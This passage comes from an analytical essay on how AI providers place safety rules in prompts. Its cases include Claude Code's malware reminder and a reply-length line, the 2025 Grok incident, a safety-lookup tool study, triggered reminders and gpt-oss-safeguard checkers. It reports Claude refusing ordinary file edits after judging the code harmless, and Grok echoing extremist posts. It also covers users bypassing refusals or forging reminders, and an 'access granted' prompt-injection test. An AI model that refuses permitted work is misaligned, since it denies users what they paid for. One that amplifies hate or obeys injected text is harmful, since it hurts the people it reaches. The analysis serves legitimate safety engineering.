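The reminder also cost money when nothing went wrong. The blog post cites another developer, who recorded Claude Code's traffic for 32 days and counted 10,040 reminders, none of them attached to actual malware. The estimated waste was 5.3 million tokens a month, or about $133. That is more than 500 tokens per reminder, but the reminder was under fifty words long, so the estimate must include more than a single reading of the text, perhaps the model's analysis of each file. The estimate also implies a price of $25 per million tokens, which is far too high if most of the tokens were cached rereads.

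Users of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agents, had the same problem. In *Regression*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one user describes Claude checking a file, deciding it wasn't malware, and then stopping anyway because it read the reminder as forbidding any edits. The user paid for each failed session. One commenter avoided the refusals by telling Claude the code was safe. Another proposed that Anthropic run the check separately and delete it from the conversation if it found nothing, which would keep the safeguard without leaving an instruction to refuse in the model's context.

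According to the blog post, Anthropic marked an earlier report of the fault as fixed in version 2.1.92 of Claude Code, but the refusals were back in version 2.1.111. The post dates the fix to February, but it probably came in early April, since Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 2.1.101 to 10 April and 2.1.111 to 16 April.

If so, it came before Opus 4.7, and an older model must have been refusing too. That weakens the blog post's explanation that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally and stopped filling in the missing condition. The post notes that Anthropic hasn't confirmed this cause and that new cybersecurity safeguards arrived with the same model. Still, the new model seems to have played some part. Bolt, a service for building apps with AI, reported that Opus 4.7 was commenting on whether ordinary code was "malicious" or "benign" and sometimes failing to finish. Bolt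 advised users to switch to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet while it worked on a fix.

Anthropic responded in its 22 April release notes, reproduced in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, which list a fix for subagents that ran on a different model from the main agent and wrongly flagged file reads with a malware warning. The fix covers only some of the refusals, and the Managed Agents complaint came after it.

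These reports are good evidence against that wording. They are weaker evidence against having a malware rule at all, because nobody measured how often Claude helped with real malware with and without the reminder. The count of zero among 10,040 file reads comes from one developer, who presumably wasn't writing malware. The blog post suggests starting the instruction with "if the file appears to be malware" and telling the model to carry on normally otherwise. That seems sensible, though the post doesn't test the new wording.

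### A line meant to shorten replies

Anthropic made a second mistake with Claude Code on the day Opus 4.7 came out. The new model was wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what happened next.

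Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no regressions. But users had been complaining about Claude Code's quality since early March, and Anthropic found three causes, of which the new line was the latest. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug had made the tool repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline and were hard to distinguish from normal variation.

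During this search, Anthropic ran ablations, removing one line at a time from the prompt and repeating the tests. It used a broader set of evaluations than before, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic deleted the line on 20 April, four days after adding it.

This length limit made the model worse at coding, even though it looks like a pure style fix. A likely reason, which Anthropic gives in the same post, is that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. Anthropic wrote the line while preparing for a quirk of Opus 4.7, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 received it too.

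Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to keep running ablations. Changes that might make the model less capable will get a waiting period and a gradual release. The 80% cut came three months later and presumably went through these checks, so "no measurable loss" is more convincing than the clean result in April. However, the checks Anthropic describes cover the quality of the work, and it doesn't mention refusals in the post.

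### Old instructions that came back in Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X when users type "@grok". At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the software that feeds Grok accidentally added instructions that xAI had already retired to its input. Grok began repeating extremist views from users' posts. xAI switched it off on X at 3:13 pm the next day, about 16 hours later. *groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces xAI's statement, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* covers the apology that followed.

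xAI used ablations to find which lines were responsible, and named three. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third asked it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging, and to go along with earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused.

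Someone sorting the prompt into safety rules and style fixes would probably have put two of the three lines under style and given them little attention. But whether an instruction affects safety can depend on what users write. Reflecting the tone of the posts does no harm on a thread about gardening, but on a thread full of hate speech it produces more hate speech.

xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying model and that none of its other services were affected. If that's right, a few lines in one product's input were enough to override what the model had learned in training. This bears directly on removing restated safety rules. The trained-in policy may hold without them in a plain prompt but fail in a prompt that also asks for engaging, irreverent replies, so a provider has to test the deletion with the rest of the production prompt in place. The incident doesn't show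 that a restated rule would have helped. The old instructions also told Grok to stick to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality", and that line didn't prevent the damage.

The explanation comes from xAI alone, and another change complicates it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on 8 July that xAI had also instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. xAI didn't discuss that change in its statement. The day after the shutdown, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". His remark fits the line about reflecting a post's tone, but it could also describe a weakness in the model.

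### What each company checked

| Case | Checks before the change | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 prompt removed | Meta's evaluation, without published figures | Röttger and colleagues: 450 questions, with and without the prompt |
| Claude Code prompt cut | Coding evaluations | An outside measurement of length |
| Malware reminder kept for Opus 4.7 | Several weeks of preparing Claude Code for the new model | Users' reports, then a partial fix |
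| Line on shorter replies added | Several weeks of tests with no regressions | Ablations on broader tests: a 3% drop |
| Old Grok instructions restored | xAI's standard tests of the model and its prompt | Ablations, then replays of the posts that had caused trouble |

Only the Llama 2 case includes a published comparison of responses to harmful and harmless requests with and without the instructions. That makes it the most relevant case to safety policies, although it's also the oldest.

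In the two Claude Code failures of April 2026, Anthropic had started tuning the tool for the new model a few weeks before the release, but the malware reminder remained. The reminder sits in the results of file reads, so a review of the system prompt alone would miss it. The Grok instructions entered through a software update. xAI tests the specialised prompt for @grok before release, but in its statement it doesn't explain how the update got past those tests. In both cases, a safer check would record and test the complete input that the model receives in the live product.

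Ablations found the harmful lines within days at xAI and Anthropic. Companies can run the same tests before a release, as OpenAI advises developers to do, and large effects like Grok's take little testing to detect. Small effects are much harder to detect. Suppose a coding agent completes half its tasks, and a prompt change lowers that by three percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level, a company needs about 4,400 tasks for each version of the prompt. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number, but a company that ran only a few hundred would still often miss the drop.

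Rare safety failures need even larger tests. In the earlier worked example, restating a policy cut harmful answers from 2% to 1.6% of harmful requests. By the same calculation, a company would need about 17,000 harmful requests per version to detect that difference reliably, and about 14,000 harmless ones to detect the accompanying half-point rise in false refusals. XSTest, with 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones, was large enough to show that Llama 2's old prompt did a great deal of damage, but it is too small to show whether a well-written safety paragraph still prevents one harmful answer in 250.

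## Supplying a policy only when it is needed

Most rules in a production prompt are irrelevant to the request the model is answering. A provider can remove a rule from the prompt and supply it only in conversations that need it, as Claude Code now does with its code review instructions. With a safety policy, the model can fetch the text using a tool, a detector can insert the text as a reminder, or a separate model can read the policy and judge the conversation. These methods keep irrelevant rules out of the model's prompt, but they all require detecting when a rule applies, and that step can fail.

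### A tool that returns the rule

In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a tool for looking up safety rules. The rules are 107 short clauses in 21 categories, such as violence, privacy and biosafety. The system prompt asks the model to be helpful and to use the tool if it finds "potential safety violations". The model writes a search query, the tool returns the three closest clauses by default, and the model decides whether they apply.

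In one example, a user asks for a fictional plan to get the floor plan of a secure building. The model searches for "unauthorized access to secure facilities" and gets clauses on bypassing safety mechanisms, exploiting security flaws and leaking secrets. It decides it can write the story if it leaves out usable detail.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models could use the tool without special training, but they refused many harmless requests. Wang and colleagues then trained them in three steps:

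1. A larger Qwen model answers harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound risky, with the tool available. Claude Haiku 4.5 cleans up the transcripts, for instance by removing reasoning that mentions search results before the search has happened. In 40% of the harmless examples, the model answers without a lookup.
2. The small model learns to imitate about 3,400 of these examples. It trains only on the text the larger model wrote, not on the clauses the tool returned.
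3. The small model practises on about 3,400 more requests with reinforcement learning. A safe reply to a harmful request earns 1.5 points, as does a safe and helpful reply to a harmless one. A malformed tool call loses 0.4 points, and a reply that pretends to have looked up the rules gets zero.

In the last step, the models began to look up rules too often. The model makes eight attempts at each request, and if most of them use the lookup tool, ordinary training mainly reinforces using it. Wang and colleagues therefore weighted each attempt in proportion to √(8/n), where n is the number of attempts of the same type (lookup or direct answer), and scaled the weights to average 1. With six lookups and two direct answers, each lookup gets a weight of about 0.85 and each direct answer about 1.46, before preset limits apply.

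The table gives the share of safe replies to harmful requests and the share of harmless requests refused, each averaged over five test sets. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 training examples whose reasoning cites safety policies, so it represents training a policy into the model.

| Setting | 4B: safe | 4B: false refusals | 8B: safe | 8B: false refusals | 14B: safe | 14B: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
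| No safety text | 65.7% | 6.0% | 68.9% | 5.1% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| One-line safety reminder, always in prompt | 77.9% | 12.5% | 84.2% | 12.7% | 88.7% | 14.4% |
| Trained-in policy (STAR-1) | 90.2% | 22.0% | 91.2% | 18.9% | 92.6% | 18.8% |
| Lookup tool, no training | 92.8% | 23.4% | 96.6% | 22.7% | 97.7% | 28.4% |
| Lookup tool, after imitation | 96.0% | 16.3% | 97.2% | 15.0% | 97.6% | 17.0% |
| Lookup tool, after reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 6.0% | 99.0% | 4.3% | 98.6% | 5.8% |

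The fully trained lookup models were by far the best, but several things besides the lookup could explain that. STAR-1 had less data and no reinforcement learning. Qwen3-Guard both graded the tests and gave the rewards in training, so the lookup models may partly have learned to satisfy it. The harmless training requests came from the same benchmark as the hardest harmless test set, where the 4B model's false refusals fell from 47% to 6% during reinforcement learning.

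The same paper includes a fairer comparison. The researchers rewrote the training examples so that the model reasoned from "my safety guidelines" with no lookup, then trained it as before. They report that this version was weaker at general reasoning, but not that it was less safe. They also tried deducting 0.1 points for each lookup on a harmless request. Within 50 training steps, the 4B model stopped looking up rules for such requests, yet 98.7% of its replies were safe and it refused 5.5% of harmless requests, about the same as the version that kept looking up rules. By then, training had apparently put most of the policy into the weights.

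The comparison with a policy that is always in the prompt is weaker still. Wang and colleagues tried one prompt that listed all 21 categories and another that always included the three closest clauses. They plot the results without giving numbers, and report that both prompts led models to match harmless requests to forbidden categories. However, those prompts told the model that it "must" refuse, while the lookup prompt told it to consider whether the request was normal, and Gupta and Tanwisuth found that stern wording alone makes models refuse more.

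The main appeal of a lookup is that the company can edit the rules without retraining. Wang and colleagues don't report changing the rules after training, so it is unclear whether their models would follow a new rule or keep applying the old ones from memory.

### A detector that adds a reminder

Software outside the model can also decide when a rule is relevant. According to Claude's published prompts, Anthropic may send reminders "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". (A classifier is a model trained to label text, often a small one.) The prompts name six, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a long-conversation reminder. Anthropic describes the long-conversation reminder as text added to the user's message that "helps Claude keep its instructions over long conversations". Claude should follow it when relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

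The long-conversation reminder addresses the worry that a rule at the top of the context window loses its effect as the chat grows. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether it works, and the prompts don't include its text. Unverified copies posted by users combine rules on users' wellbeing with bans on flattery and emojis, so the reminder may have included style fixes as well as safety rules.

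Because Anthropic attaches the reminder to the user's message, a user can forge one. The prompts therefore include a rule that Anthropic never sends a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions. If Claude follows that rule, a forged reminder can only make it stricter.

Some users dislike the reminders. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald complains that the long-conversation reminder visibly turns Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic, and wants safety mechanisms kept out of sight. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a 2026 blog post in the voice of an AI companion, describes the text as already hidden from the user. Both could be right if Claude mentions a hidden reminder in its reply. The post also reports that many people began getting reminders again after Anthropic updated its policy pages. These complaints come from people who noticed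 the reminders, and they don't show how often a reminder helped or went unnoticed.

The published description of the reminders has hardly changed. *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, by jsynowiec, lists the reminders section among the parts that have stayed the same since Anthropic introduced them. The wording is also identical in the prompts for Fable 5 in June 2026 and Opus 5 in November. The published prompts would not show any change in how often reminders appear or what they contain.

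Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains how outside developers can now add an instruction partway through a conversation and give it the rank of a system instruction. A forged tag in a user's message doesn't get that rank. Developers can also set such a message to apply to one turn only, after which it uses no tokens. Without this setting, reminders could pile up over a long chat and make the model steadily more cautious. It is unclear whether the Claude apps use either feature.

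A detector also produces false alarms, and badly worded text can turn a false alarm into a refusal, as happened with the malware reminder in Claude Code. The detectors that send some Fable requests to Opus 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic notes that it tuned them conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests.

### A separate model that reads the policy

A separate checker can apply a policy without including it in the prompt of the model that answers the user. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such checkers with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Each takes a written policy and a piece of text, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and gives a verdict. A developer can revise the policy by editing the document. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary classifiers,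 which need retraining whenever the policy changes.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the test results. In the first column of figures, the model was given several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right on every policy. The other two columns give F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that were bad with the share of bad texts that the model flagged. A perfect score is 100%.

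| Model | Several policies, all correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal checker) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before checker training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

ToxicChat is the closest thing here to a test with one policy, because the model got a single short prompt adapted from OpenAI's rules. Its F1 scores can't be compared directly with the first column. The 46.3% score could reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies the test behind that score included, but if there were ten, and errors on each were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get all ten right 46.3% of the time. Still, a provider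 that checks a reply against its whole policy at once should expect at least one wrong verdict fairly often.

OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better, so a dedicated classifier may be better for complex risks. gpt-oss-safeguard is also slow and takes a lot of computing power to run on all content. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing power in some of its launches.

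The checker may have to read text in which an attacker has put instructions. In a chat test, users tried to make each model say "access granted" against its system message. The larger checker resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller one in 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the same models before checker training. OpenAI doesn't recommend using the checkers for chat, and judging a text is a different task, so these figures only suggest that the checkers may be vulnerable to such instructions.

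### One question about a child's medicine

The Opus 5 prompt includes a rule on children's medicines, which covers questions such as how much paracetamol to give a six-year-old. The rule is about 210 words (280 tokens), and Claude reads it on every turn even though few users ask about the subject. The table compares keeping the rule in the prompt with the three alternatives. The costs use Fable 5.2's prices and assume 100 million turns a day, of which one in a thousand concerns children's medicine.

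| Design | What the answering model reads | If the trigger misses | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the prompt | The rule, on every turn | There is no trigger | $5,600 |
| Lookup tool | A tool description on every turn, and the rule after a search | The model relies on its training and may give a dose from memory | About $6,600 |
| Triggered reminder | The rule, on flagged turns | The same | $224, plus the detector |
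| Separate checker | Nothing extra | The reply goes out unchecked | Depends on how many replies the checker reads |

The lookup tool costs more than the rule it replaces, and would save money only if it replaced a much longer policy. Wang and colleagues' prompt for the tool is around 200 words, or roughly 300 tokens, which the model has to process on every turn. Each search also adds output, which I estimate at 100 tokens.

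The reminder is cheap because the rule is rarely relevant. Text added on demand isn't cached, so it costs the full input price, which on Fable 5.2 is 40 times the cached price. A reminder added on more than one turn in 40 costs more than keeping the rule in the prompt.

A detector should easily flag the parent's first message, because it names a medicine and a child's age. Two hours later the parent might write, "She's still hot. Can she have another spoonful?" A detector that reads only the newest message would find neither a medicine nor an age. If the rule is in the system prompt, the model can read it along with the earlier conversation.

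The model might not use the lookup tool even for the first message. Wang and colleagues' prompt tells it to search when it suspects a violation, and a parent asking about paracetamol isn't violating anything. The rule explains the danger, which is that small children tolerate little error and products differ. A model that doesn't already know this has no reason to look up the rule.

Checkers work better for rules about what to withhold, such as synthesis instructions, than for rules about how to help. The Opus 5 rule mostly tells Claude how to answer, for example by asking for the child's age and weight if the parent gave neither. A checker could catch a reply that gives a dose from memory, but it can't write a better reply, and the answering model would need the rule's instructions to write one.

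Missed triggers also reduce the benefit of a safety rule against deliberate misuse. In the earlier example, text that was always in the prompt cut harmful answers from 20 to 16 per thousand harmful requests. If a trigger fires on only half of the requests that training gets wrong, it prevents 2 harmful answers instead of 4. Half is a guess, but the trigger probably tends to miss the same requests that training gets wrong, especially with a lookup, where the same weights determine whether the model searches for the policy and whether it complies with the request.

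The reduction in false refusals is uncertain for a similar reason. Even if a reminder fires on only 1% of harmless requests, those are the ones that sound dangerous, and a safety rule causes most of its false refusals on such requests.

A provider can make a lookup more reliable by keeping its condition in the prompt and moving only the details out. A line such as "Before giving a medicine dose for a child, look up the rule" takes about 16 tokens and would cost $320 a day in the example above. The model then doesn't have to infer which subjects have rules. But the line can become outdated like any other instruction. If the company extends the rule to pregnant women and forgets to edit the line, the model may never look up the new part.
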